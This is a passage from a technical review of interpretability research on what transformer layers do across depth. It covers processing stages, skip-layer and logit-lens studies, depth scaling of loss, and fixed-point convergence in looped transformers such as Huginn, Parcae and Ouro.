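They call the first stage *detokenization*. A long word such as "refurbishments" enters the model as several tokens, and the early layers combine them. These layers attend mostly to nearby positions. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier tokens of a word to its last token, which attends most strongly to the word's first token. The head shows no such pattern on unrelated tokens. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding table, which would explain why no model works without it. Csordás and colleagues caution that the wider trend in attention is ambiguous, because later heads that give less weight to the five preceding tokens may be reading from further back or from more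 positions.

The next stage is *feature engineering*. To detect it, Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the state at each layer to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain next-token predictions. A layer can therefore help determine a word's meaning without bringing the logit lens prediction closer to the answer, and a test of refinement based only on next-token loss would miss this.

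In *prediction ensembling*, which begins around the midpoint, the model turns these features into candidate next tokens. The evidence comes from two kinds of MLP neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons make a small set of tokens much more likely, and suppression neurons make a small set much less likely. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit-lens prediction approaches the final prediction fastest in the layers where the number of prediction neurons is rising.

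Lad and colleagues also tested whether these neurons work together, by trying to predict from their activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Classifiers that used several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, although a trained classifier can combine their signals in ways that the model doesn't. The experiment also doesn't show "ensembling" in the sense of averaging several noisy estimates of the same change, because each neuron may contribute a different clue.

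The last stage, *residual sharpening*, occupies roughly the final tenth of the stack. In this stage, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and in all 16 models the MLP outputs have their largest norm near the end. To test the idea, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half made the final prediction more concentrated on a few tokens than repeating an earlier block did. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, which is better evidence because a more concentrated prediction can still be wrong. This is one of the few results in which running a trained layer again acts like a further step of refinement.

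Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may depart from the average pattern.

### What the second half of the stack does

Csordás and colleagues also find a change near the midpoint, but they describe the later layers differently. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 70B on only 10 random GSM8K problems. Relative to the length of the stream, contributions are fairly steady in the first half, drop sharply around the middle, especially in the attention sublayers, and grow again in the last few layers. The cosine between contribution and stream also changes around the middle, from negative in most of the first half, which suggests erasing, to positive in the second half, which suggests strengthening.

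The experiments with skipped layers are more informative. Csordás and colleagues recorded the contribution c of every layer in a normal run, then skipped one layer and recorded the new contribution c′ of each later layer. They measured the effect on a later layer as

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

and took the largest value over all positions and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, even though doing so affected the final probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the output.

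They call these adjustments refinement, but layers that refine a shared estimate should depend on one another. In the regression example from the previous section, each layer removes half of the remaining error. If the second layer is skipped, the third receives twice the usual error and writes −0.5 instead of −0.25, a relative change of 1. In Llama's second half the dependence was weak, as it could be if each layer added a separate adjustment. This fits ensemble averaging, or a division of labour among specialized layers, better than it fits step-by-step correction.

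Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. The effect drops sharply at the midpoint, which depth alone doesn't explain. Some decline with depth is unavoidable because a layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. The sharp drop suggests that the second half mostly works on predicting the next token at each position and computes few intermediate results that later positions use.

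At about the same depth, the logit lens prediction starts to approach the final one, and its top five tokens increasingly match the final top five. Together with the skipping results, this is good evidence that the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly gathers and combines information and the second half mainly works on the output. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B was different. Its early layers seemed to add information to the residual stream without building on one another's results from earlier positions, and the model began to integrate information across the text only around layer 40. A single layer then moved much of the accumulated information to later positions. The late layers of that model therefore combine information as well as adjusting the prediction.

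If additional layers composed new features, a deeper model's top layers should contain features that a shallower model lacks. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, layers instead matched by relative depth, so they describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one. Fitting the maps for this single pair of models took 80 GPU-days. A good linear match also shows only that two layers hold similar information, not that they compute it in the same way. The extra layers can still be useful. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted better performance even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

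### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by composing intermediate results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, which is an average of the layer numbers l weighted by each layer's measured effect e(l):

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

For example, if layer 10 has an effect of 3 and layer 50 an effect of 1, the score is (30 + 50)/4 = 20. A model that relied more on its late layers for hard problems would score higher on them. Csordás and colleagues used the MATH dataset, whose problems are labeled by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining a known number of facts. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

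Replacing the state at one position with an uninformative average gave the same result. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers needed for later steps stopped mattering at about the same layer as those needed for earlier steps. If the model had worked through the steps in order across its layers, the numbers needed for later steps should have kept mattering into later layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on HellaSwag (a test of everyday language understanding), GSM8K and problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and concluded that effective depth was largely the same on all three. It was no greater in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. They think these models benefit from writing longer text rather than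 from processing each token more deeply.

"Effective depth" depends heavily on how it is defined. Hu and colleagues use three definitions of the transition, placing it where the cosine between contributions and the stream turns positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, or where the overlap between their top-five lists exceeds 0.3. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, these give layers 27–30, 40–42 and 45 respectively. By the divergence measure, one small reasoning model had its transition at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Their table also shows a pattern that their summary doesn't mention. In all three 14B models, the cosine turned positive three to five layers later on the two mathematics tests than on HellaSwag, but no later on AIME than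 on the much easier GSM8K. The transition may therefore depend slightly on the kind of task, even where it doesn't depend on difficulty.

Gupta and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that models use more depth for harder predictions. They found that the tuned lens first ranks the model's eventual output at the top around layer 5 for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. But the lens ranks common words at the top in early layers almost regardless of the text, so a default guess counts as an early prediction when the eventual output is "the".

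Their result on factual answers is harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B gave a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens emerged at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Once the first token is in the text, the rest of the answer is easier to predict, and the prediction is readable at an earlier layer.

These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Gupta and colleagues measured when an answer becomes readable, which may be long before the layers stop changing the state. The depth score measures which layers affect later positions, so it largely leaves out work on the current token, where Csordás and colleagues found the second half of the stack most active. It also uses maximum effects, so one difficult token can give an otherwise easy problem a high score. And the written solution to a hard problem may have many steps, each no harder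 than those of an easy problem. The flat score is evidence that the model doesn't work through a problem step by step in its upper layers and pass the results on, but it doesn't rule out every kind of adaptive depth.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) revisits the question with a relational reasoning task of controllable difficulty. Among GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, those whose training preserved their general language ability did not reach plausible predictions sooner on easier problems, but they did use more of their early layers to integrate information. Models trained with fewer restrictions used more layers for integration overall and also reached plausible predictions sooner on easier problems.

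Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, which used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data changed little. So ordinary transformers can learn to adapt their depth, and the fixed pattern in large pretrained models probably results in large part from how they are trained.

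### How the loss falls as models get deeper

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the states before and after each layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. They sorted about two million tokens by these patterns and found two groups. The middle layers turned the state by roughly even amounts for 99.6% of tokens and barely turned it for the other 0.4%.

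The tokens that stopped early were mostly the first tokens of documents, which have no preceding text, so they reveal little about easy predictions in general. Under composition, many easy tokens should stop early, and they don't. Together with Gupta and colleagues' results, this means that the output "the" may be readable at layer 5 while the layers above continue to change the state by the usual amount. The evenness of the updates also doesn't show whether those later changes improve the prediction.

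Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of layers. Each layer therefore takes a smaller step in deeper models, as both the smooth path and ensemble averaging predict. To distinguish the two, Liu and colleagues worked out how quickly the loss should fall with depth under each.

Let e be the distance between the state the model reaches and the best state it could have reached. The best state minimizes the loss, so the extra loss is proportional to e² when e is small.

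Under ensemble averaging, each layer adds 1/n of an estimate whose error has a typical size s, which puts an error of s/n into the stream. When errors are independent, their squares add up:

e² ≈ n · (s/n)² = s²/n

The extra loss is therefore proportional to 1/n, an exponent of 1.

On a smooth path, each layer covers 1/n of the route in a straight line. The true direction changes by an amount proportional to 1/n during that stretch, so the layer ends up off course by about 1/n · 1/n = 1/n². If these errors are independent,

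e² ≈ n · (1/n²)² = 1/n³

which gives an exponent of 3. If they all point the same way, e is about n · 1/n² = 1/n, and the exponent is 2. Doubling the number of layers thus halves the extra loss under averaging, but cuts it to a quarter or an eighth on a smooth path.

The smooth-path calculation assumes that training has found the best direction for each step. If every layer's direction is wrong by a fixed amount, the error per step is proportional to 1/n, and the exponent is 1, as it is under averaging.

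Liu and colleagues checked these predictions with small residual networks that had MLPs but no attention. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its state followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, its state moved more like a random walk, and the exponent stayed near 1. A student design that follows smooth curves more accurately raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it at 1 for the random one. These results strongly support the theory in small networks, but they don't establish which kind of teacher resembles natural language.

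For language models, they used about 200 results from the Chinchilla project, a 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and training data. They fitted the formula

L = A/m^α + B/n^β + C/D^γ + L₀

where m is the model's width, n its depth, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model could avoid. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. The value became 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count, on the grounds that those layers behave differently. An exponent of 3 is far outside this range, and the average error of the fit was only 0.4%.

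However, the formula is an assumption, and it treats width and depth as separate sources of loss. The Chinchilla models generally get wider as they get deeper, which makes the two effects hard to separate. More seriously, an exponent of 1 also fits a smooth path with incomplete training. In the small networks, training was slowest when the teacher's output was concentrated on a few options, as next-word probabilities often are. Liu and colleagues reply that they are asking about the loss after training has converged, but it is debatable whether large language models reach that point.

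Their other evidence against a smooth path is that the contributions of neighbouring layers in language models are close to perpendicular, whereas steps along a smooth curve should point in similar directions. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the contributions in the students of the smooth teacher were far from parallel too. The data do rule out strict composition in most middle layers. Ensemble averaging is a plausible explanation of the rest, but Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

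Their own main qualification combines averaging with stages. The layers may form functional groups, each with a different job, and the layers within a group may average their errors. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups without creating new ones. This would explain why the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model match by relative depth.

As an illustration, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the tower's name with noise so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a state at the tower's name helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring one at "downtown" helped in a later group. Within each group, the recovery varied irregularly from layer to layer, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant computation. But restoring a state brings back everything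 that earlier layers wrote there, so recovery at many layers doesn't require many layers to have computed the fact. The experiment also used only one prompt and one draw of noise, and the smaller Pythia models couldn't answer correctly even with the name intact.

### Similar responses, different contributions

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found a form of repetition that the angles between contributions don't show. They compared how layers respond to small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian, J, is the matrix that describes this response, and it can be split by singular value decomposition into J = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions to which the layer is most sensitive, the columns of U are the output directions in which it responds, and S gives the strength of each response.

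To compare two layers, Aubry and colleagues take the K strongest directions of layer k and use them to describe the Jacobian of layer l:

A = U(k)ᵀ · J(l) · V(k)

If the two layers share their strongest directions, A is close to S(l), the table of layer l's own response strengths. Coupling is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the difference between A and S(l) to the sum of those strengths, so it is 1 when the directions match perfectly.

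In more than 30 language models, layers were coupled only after training. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew steadily during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Aubry and colleagues suggest that training produces something close to a simple iterative process. The steps of gradient descent on a fixed regression problem would also be coupled, because each step responds to the state in the same way.

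This can be consistent with the nearly perpendicular contributions that Liu and colleagues found, because two layers can respond identically to changes in their input and still add different vectors. If one layer adds 0.1h + b to its input h and the next adds 0.1h + c, their Jacobians are the same for any vectors b and c, but their contributions may point in very different directions. Coupling therefore shows that layers respond similarly to changes in their input, not that they repeat the same update.

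Another measurement by Aubry and colleagues is consistent with this. Their line-shape score measures how straight a state's path through the layers is once every step is rescaled to length 1. It divides the number of steps by the distance between the path's two ends, so a straight line scores 1. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. A path of 40 mutually perpendicular steps would score √40, or about 6.3, so the paths in untrained models are much like random walks. Over 40 steps, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.03 between pairs of steps, so neighbouring steps can still be almost perpendicular even though training makes the path straighter.

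Coupling was also higher in models with better benchmark scores, and it accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Since both coupling and accuracy rise during training, the correlation may simply reflect which models had more or better training.

### One layer in place of six

The tabular models that Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied allow a more direct test of repetition, because they are small enough to retrain. In six existing models, skipping an early layer usually hurt performance most, and skipping a middle or late layer did little harm. Skipping an early layer did less harm in two models that process the table more heavily before the main stack, so early layers may matter partly because they convert raw input into a usable form. The last layer mattered less than it does in language models. Running certain layers twice slightly improved two of the models.

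Swapping layers did more harm in these models than in language models. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that the layers depend on one another in a fixed order, or that a swap is harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once. The size of each layer's update may also matter. These models have few layers, so each layer has to change the representation more, and the effect of a swap grows with the product of the two layers' updates.

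They also identify four stages, but with different names and boundaries from those of Lad and colleagues. The model first maps the table into a workable representation, then builds features and labels, then aligns the result with the decoder, and finally calibrates the prediction. The alignment stage was clearly visible in only two of the six models, which suggests that stages depend on the task and architecture as well as depth.

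Finally, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained three versions of a small tabular model: one with six different layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer up to six times. The single layer used once was clearly worse. The repeated layer performed almost as well as the six different layers with about 20% of the parameters, so six different transformations were unnecessary for this task. The result doesn't show that the ordinary six-layer model had learned to repeat itself, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by different methods. They also note that the experiment was small and that the repeated-layer model performed worse than the best tabular models.

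## Convergence across depth: does the state settle?

Rezaei Balef and colleagues applied a single layer six times, but it could be applied any number of times, so one can ask where its state would end up. An ordinary transformer has no more layers to apply after its last one, so convergence has a strict meaning for looped transformers and only a looser one for ordinary models.

### Two meanings of convergence

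In a looped transformer, let S be the block of layers that the model repeats and x(t) the state after t passes through it:

x(t+1) = S(x(t))

A fixed point x* satisfies S(x*) = x*. The state converges to x* if the distance between them, ‖x(t) − x*‖, shrinks toward zero. If S is a contraction, meaning it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below 1, then it has exactly one fixed point and the state converges to it from any starting point. The rule that moves the state half of the remaining distance to 1 is a contraction with a constant of 0.5.

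For an ordinary stack, the weaker claim remains that layers' contributions shrink toward the top, but even that pattern would be ambiguous. A late layer may write little because the state has settled, or because the layer's weights are small and it would write little into any state. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by perturbing the state and checking whether later layers bring it back, or by running trained layers again and checking whether they still change the state.

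### How a growing stream imitates convergence

A common measure of settling is the cosine between the states before and after a layer. This cosine can approach 1 even when every layer changes the state by the same amount. For example, if the state at layer l is h(l) = (l, 1), every layer adds (1, 0), yet the cosine approaches 1 as l grows.

| Layers compared | Length of the update | Update relative to the state | Cosine between the states |
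|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.949 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.9989 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9999 |

Dividing the update by the length of the state doesn't help, because that ratio falls for the same reason. Only the length of the update itself shows that the state hasn't settled.

The cosine does reflect a real trend, though. The state's direction approaches (1, 0), and because sublayers and the output step read a normalized copy of the state, their input becomes steadier. Part of that steadiness comes from dilution, since the second number falls from 0.71 at layer 1 to 0.10 at layer 10 in the normalized copy, although no layer changes it in the state itself.

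In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found this illusion of convergence in looped transformers with random weights. In the standard design, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads, the stream itself grew without bound. Its cosine similarity with the final state was still high because each pass added less and less relative to what was already there.

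### The last layers of ordinary models

Growth of the stream makes late changes look small, so large late changes are stronger evidence that the state has not settled. The previous section described such changes in Pythia-410M, Llama 3.1 70B and the 16 models that Lad and colleagues examined. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which the final layers differ substantially from the fairly uniform middle ones.

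Most middle layers in Pythia-410M rotated the state by similar amounts, with no sign that the rotation was shrinking. So the state doesn't appear to settle in the middle of the stack, leaving the last layers only to convert it into an output. Training also does little to make the state settle in an ordinary model, because the loss depends only on the final state. A state that is still changing when it reaches the output step scores as well as one that has settled, provided it is in the right place.

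### Four looped models

In looped models the strict question has an answer. Such a model often has a few ordinary layers before the loop, which prepare the text, and a few after it, which turn the result into a prediction. It may also have input injection, which means that every pass combines the current state with the prepared text, so the loop keeps receiving the text that it is processing. Blayney and colleagues compared four models:

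| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125, 3.5B parameters | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae, 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro, 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

Retrofitted Llama began as the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B and became a looped model through further training. The other three had loops from the start.

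Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 random GSM8K test problems with their written solutions. For each layer, they treated the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point and measured its plain distance from the state after every earlier pass. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae quickly came close to this point and stayed there, while Ouro kept drifting.

Distance to an endpoint always ends at zero, so the fall alone doesn't show that a state settles. This was the weakness of the ResNet evidence from 2016. The evidence here is stronger because of how quickly the distance falls. After 8 of 128 steps, a random walk is typically still about 97% as far from its endpoint as it was at the start. A quick early approach to the endpoint, followed by many steps spent close to it, is therefore good evidence of settling.

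### Fixed points in a cycle

If the whole block has a fixed point, each layer's output at that point stays the same from one loop to the next, but the outputs can differ between layers. For example, a loop could have two layers, where the first turns x into x/2 + 2 and the second turns x into x/2 − 1. Starting from 8, the successive states are 6, 2, 3, 0.5, 2.25 and 0.125. With more loops, the first layer's output approaches 2 and the second's approaches 0.

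If B₂(B₁(x*)) = x*, then y* = B₁(x*) satisfies B₁(B₂(y*)) = y*, so the state between the layers also returns to itself after a full cycle. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers and call the result a cyclic fixed point. In a two-dimensional projection of retrofitted Llama's states, later passes trace the same closed path.

In the example, the first layer eventually adds 2 on every pass and the second subtracts 2, so neither contribution shrinks to zero. A looped model's state can therefore stop changing from one pass to the next while its layers keep making large changes that cancel within each pass. The model can converge in this sense even if the third claim, which concerned the contributions of single layers, fails.

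The predictions can move in cycles as well. Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice science questions. In Ouro's later passes, accuracy started high, fell in the early layers of the block and recovered by the end. Ouro has no separate layers for producing the output, so each new pass first converts a readable prediction back into an internal form. Its predictions may still improve from one pass to the next without improving at every layer. In Huginn, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to extract the correct answer rose with each of roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off, as it should if the state is refined and then settles. More generally, each pass through a looped block often repeated the stages of inference that an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth.

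A few tokens never settle. Some orbit, returning periodically to the same states, and others drift steadily in one direction. On GSM8K, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle without a system prompt. With a long prompt describing the assistant's personality, the share was 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. In retrofitted Llama the share rounded to zero. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye. They counted a token as settled if its cosine similarity with the final state was at least 0.95 on 90% of the passes, so a token in a small orbit would also count as settled.

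### Why a stable state gives stable attention

In a looped transformer, an attention head uses the same weights on every pass and computes its scores from the states at pairs of positions. If the states stop changing, the attention pattern stops changing too. Blayney and colleagues also bound how much the pattern can change before the states settle.

Let X be the matrix of normalized states that a head reads, with one row per position, and let M be the product of the two weight matrices that determine its scores. The scores are X M Xᵀ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions the head uses. If the states change by Δ from one pass to the next, the scores change by

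(Δ M X_newᵀ + X_old M Δᵀ)/√d

Each term contains one factor Δ. If the states never exceed a size B and M has size κ, the change in the scores is at most 2Bκ‖Δ‖/√d. The softmax function at most halves this, which gives

change in attention ≤ Bκ‖Δ‖/√d

Halving the change in the states therefore halves the largest possible change in attention. Measurements over eight passes are consistent with this, since each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes.

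Attention can be stable while the state is still changing, so stable attention over a few passes is weak evidence of a stable state. A head that gives nearly all its weight to the first token can keep doing so while everything else in the state changes. Ouro's state never settled, yet its attention patterns were highly similar over the first eight passes and diverged only later.

### Why feeding the input back in helps

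A contraction gradually removes all trace of its starting state. If the text enters only through that starting state, the model loses the text too. Take the rule x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t). It settles, but always at 0. Now let every pass add a number e that stands for the text:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + e

With e = 1, the state runs 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 from one start and 10, 6, 4, 3 from another, and both approach 2. With e = 3, the limit is 6. The result no longer depends on the start but still depends on the text. Injection alone doesn't guarantee that the state settles. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, each pass adds e to the full previous state, so with e = 1 the state runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing.

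For vectors, Blayney and colleagues use a formulation from the developers of Parcae:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e)

The matrix A controls how much of the old state carries over, B feeds in the text, and R covers everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the state settles when the spectral radius of A is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of A's eigenvalues, roughly the factor by which each repeated application of A stretches or shrinks a vector. Without injection, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1, so the linear part doesn't pull the state toward any particular value.

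In trained models, Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 for retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 for similar conversions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2. At 0.48, the linear part shrinks a deviation to less than a thousandth of its size in ten passes. Huginn had the lowest value, 0.24, but the condition doesn't strictly apply to it because the equation assumes an unnormalized stream, and Huginn, like Ouro, normalizes the stream itself.

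Even where the equation holds, ignoring R is a serious simplification. The rule x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·(x(t) − 2) has a carryover factor of 1 but still converges to 2, because the added term moves x halfway to 2 at each step. A strong enough R can also push the state away when A alone would contract. The measured values make settling plausible in these models, but the direct evidence is the distances over 128 passes.

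Blayney and colleagues also compared designs in 12-layer models with random weights. Input injection produced stable fixed points with most ways of normalizing, and every design without injection was unstable. Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps was unstable even with injection, so its drift may have more than one cause. They then trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number replaced A, using 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With the number at 0.25, the model's prediction error stayed steady far beyond 16 loops, while at 1 the stream kept growing and the error rose. Because little else differed between the models, this is the best evidence that a stable state helps a model run extra loops without its error rising. The extra loops don't necessarily improve the answer, though, since passes after the fixed point change nothing and a state can settle on a wrong answer.

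Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, report a worse failure without injection. They trained 100-million-parameter models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21 to 26 with injection and from 40 to 9,349 without it. Injection may not explain the whole difference, because in the runs without it they also froze the embeddings and the layers before the loop.

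### When each token settles

Averages over a text can hide differences between its tokens. Huang and colleagues built a 100-million-parameter model on Huginn's design, trained it with five loops on average, and measured when each token settled. They counted a token as settled from the first loop after which its state changed by less than 2% in every loop through loop 32. All but two of the 13,709 positions in eight texts settled, but at quite different depths. The rank correlation between a token's position and the loop at which it settled was only 0.14, and within single texts it ranged from −0.10 to 0.47.

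Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. This can happen under a causal mask because a 2% threshold allows some residual change, and an unsettled earlier token barely affects a later one that gives it little weight. A position can stop changing completely only if every position it attends to has stopped too.

The measure divides each change by the length of the state, so a growing state could have produced the same result. Huang and colleagues have evidence against this explanation from a related model trained with 25 loops on average. They compared the keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from each position, at intervals of five loops. The change fell from 1.23% at loop 25 to 0.59% at loop 160, while the length of these vectors stayed almost constant. The decline is slow for a contraction, which would have removed most of the difference long before loop 160. The model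 stored its states in a 16-bit format that can round a number by about 0.4%, so part of the remaining change may be rounding error. Huang and colleagues say the measurements don't establish contraction everywhere.

They also tested for settling through the model's behaviour. During text generation, they had each new token read earlier tokens' keys and values only from the final loop, instead of from the matching loop. If earlier tokens settle quickly, this change should make little difference. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a varying number of loops, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.1% to 47.6%. In a model of the same size trained with exactly five loops, it fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

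Looping alone thus doesn't make a model settle. With a fixed number of loops, each loop can learn a different function, much as the layers of an ordinary stack can. Varying the number during training prevents this, because any loop might be the last. Huang and colleagues got a similar effect by keeping the number at five but basing weight updates only on the last two loops. Perplexity then rose only from 22.3 at 5 loops to 22.7 at 64. They attribute this to the training rewarding the block for mapping whatever state it receives to a good prediction, which favours states that further loops leave unchanged.

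### What happens before the state settles

Measurements taken after a state has settled reveal little about how the model got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Once a state is at a fixed point, by definition, skipping a pass changes nothing and successive passes respond identically to small disturbances. Both would be true whether the model reached that point in three complex passes or approached it gradually.

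Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple tasks with binary digits. Some handled longer inputs perfectly, and others failed on all of them. Yet in each of the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping one pass preserved every correct answer. Similarity between passes also didn't distinguish the models that handled longer inputs from those that failed.

They propose measuring the first loop after which the decoded answer at a position never changes again. Unlike the settling depth of Chen, Peng and colleagues, this measure requires the answer to stay fixed. If the loop number stays constant as inputs get longer, the model is using a shortcut or simple refinement, but if it grows in proportion to length, the model is working through the input in order.

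In the main task, each input token stands for one way of reordering four or five objects, and at every position the model must give the combined effect of all the reorderings so far. Models that learned the task solved it from left to right, advancing a constant number of positions per loop. This number depended on the training conditions. With four objects, models advanced one position per loop when trained with as many loops as positions, two when trained with half as many loops, and four when trained with a quarter as many.

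In such a model, position 30 settles about three times as late as position 10. The correlation of 0.14 in Huang and colleagues' language model is far from this pattern, so nothing suggests that its loops work through a text in order. The comparison is loose, since most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a calculation that runs through every earlier token.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the loop restores a settled state after it is disturbed, by overwriting the stored result at positions the model had already solved. One model trained on five objects corrected nearly all of the errors within one loop, while three others kept the wrong value almost every time. In normal operation, all four had held their results steady and so appeared to be at fixed points, but only the first model's fixed point attracted nearby states.

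Some models reached the right answer but lost it after more loops. In one group trained on four objects with few loops, accuracy on inputs of length 32 rose from 38% after 4 loops to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to small models on tasks of this kind and leave Huginn and Ouro to future work.

### Running the layers of ordinary models again

Experimenters can also turn part of a trained ordinary model into a loop, to see whether its layers work as general refinement steps.

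Simply repeating layers usually hurts performance. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* tested every possible range of layers in Gemma-2-2B, running each range three times. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell below the normal 68.75% in every case and sometimes came close to chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, also found that simple repetition almost always hurt. Six passes through a block lowered the average score on 16 tasks by nearly 18 percentage points. The benefit that Lad and colleagues saw from running late layers twice therefore seems to be an exception.

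This counts against the idea that middle layers compute their contribution from the remaining error. A layer that covers half the distance to a target can safely run again. One that adds 2 takes the state from 0 to a target of 2 on the first run and to 4 on the second. But a refining layer could also fail when run twice, if it overshoots or if later layers can't handle a state further along than any they received in training.

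Both studies got better results by making the extra passes gentler. Chen, Li and colleagues treat a block's normal update as one large step along a path and replace it with K smaller steps. With g(x) for the output of the block, each small step is

x ← (1 − 1/K)·x + (1/K)·g(x)

The method then averages the result with the block's normal output. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 changed by no more than that, and 6 got worse. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the reported gains use the best configuration for a model family, but a stricter test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with the layers chosen in advance, still improved all eight accuracy benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The method worked only on short runs of layers. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, looping four middle layers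 raised the average by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by almost 28.

Small steps follow the path more finely but don't go further along it, so these gains are not extra refinement. In the regression example, where the target is 2, two normal steps take w from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. Two half-size steps take it to 0.5 and then to 0.875, which is further from the target than w is after a single normal step.

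It is also uncertain whether the finer path is better. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that the small steps approximate the network's target endpoint, but the layers above the block learned to work with the result of the single large step. In the paper's tiny example network, the error was 0.015 without any loop, 0.36 with two small steps and 2.88 with two plain passes. The small steps therefore increased the error, though much less than plain repetition did.

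They also tried methods meant to find fixed points quickly by extrapolating from a few passes to the result of many. None reliably did better, and they infer that the middle of a pretrained transformer "is not contractive in any useful sense". The middle layers might still have a fixed point that the layers above can't use, and a benchmark score wouldn't show it.

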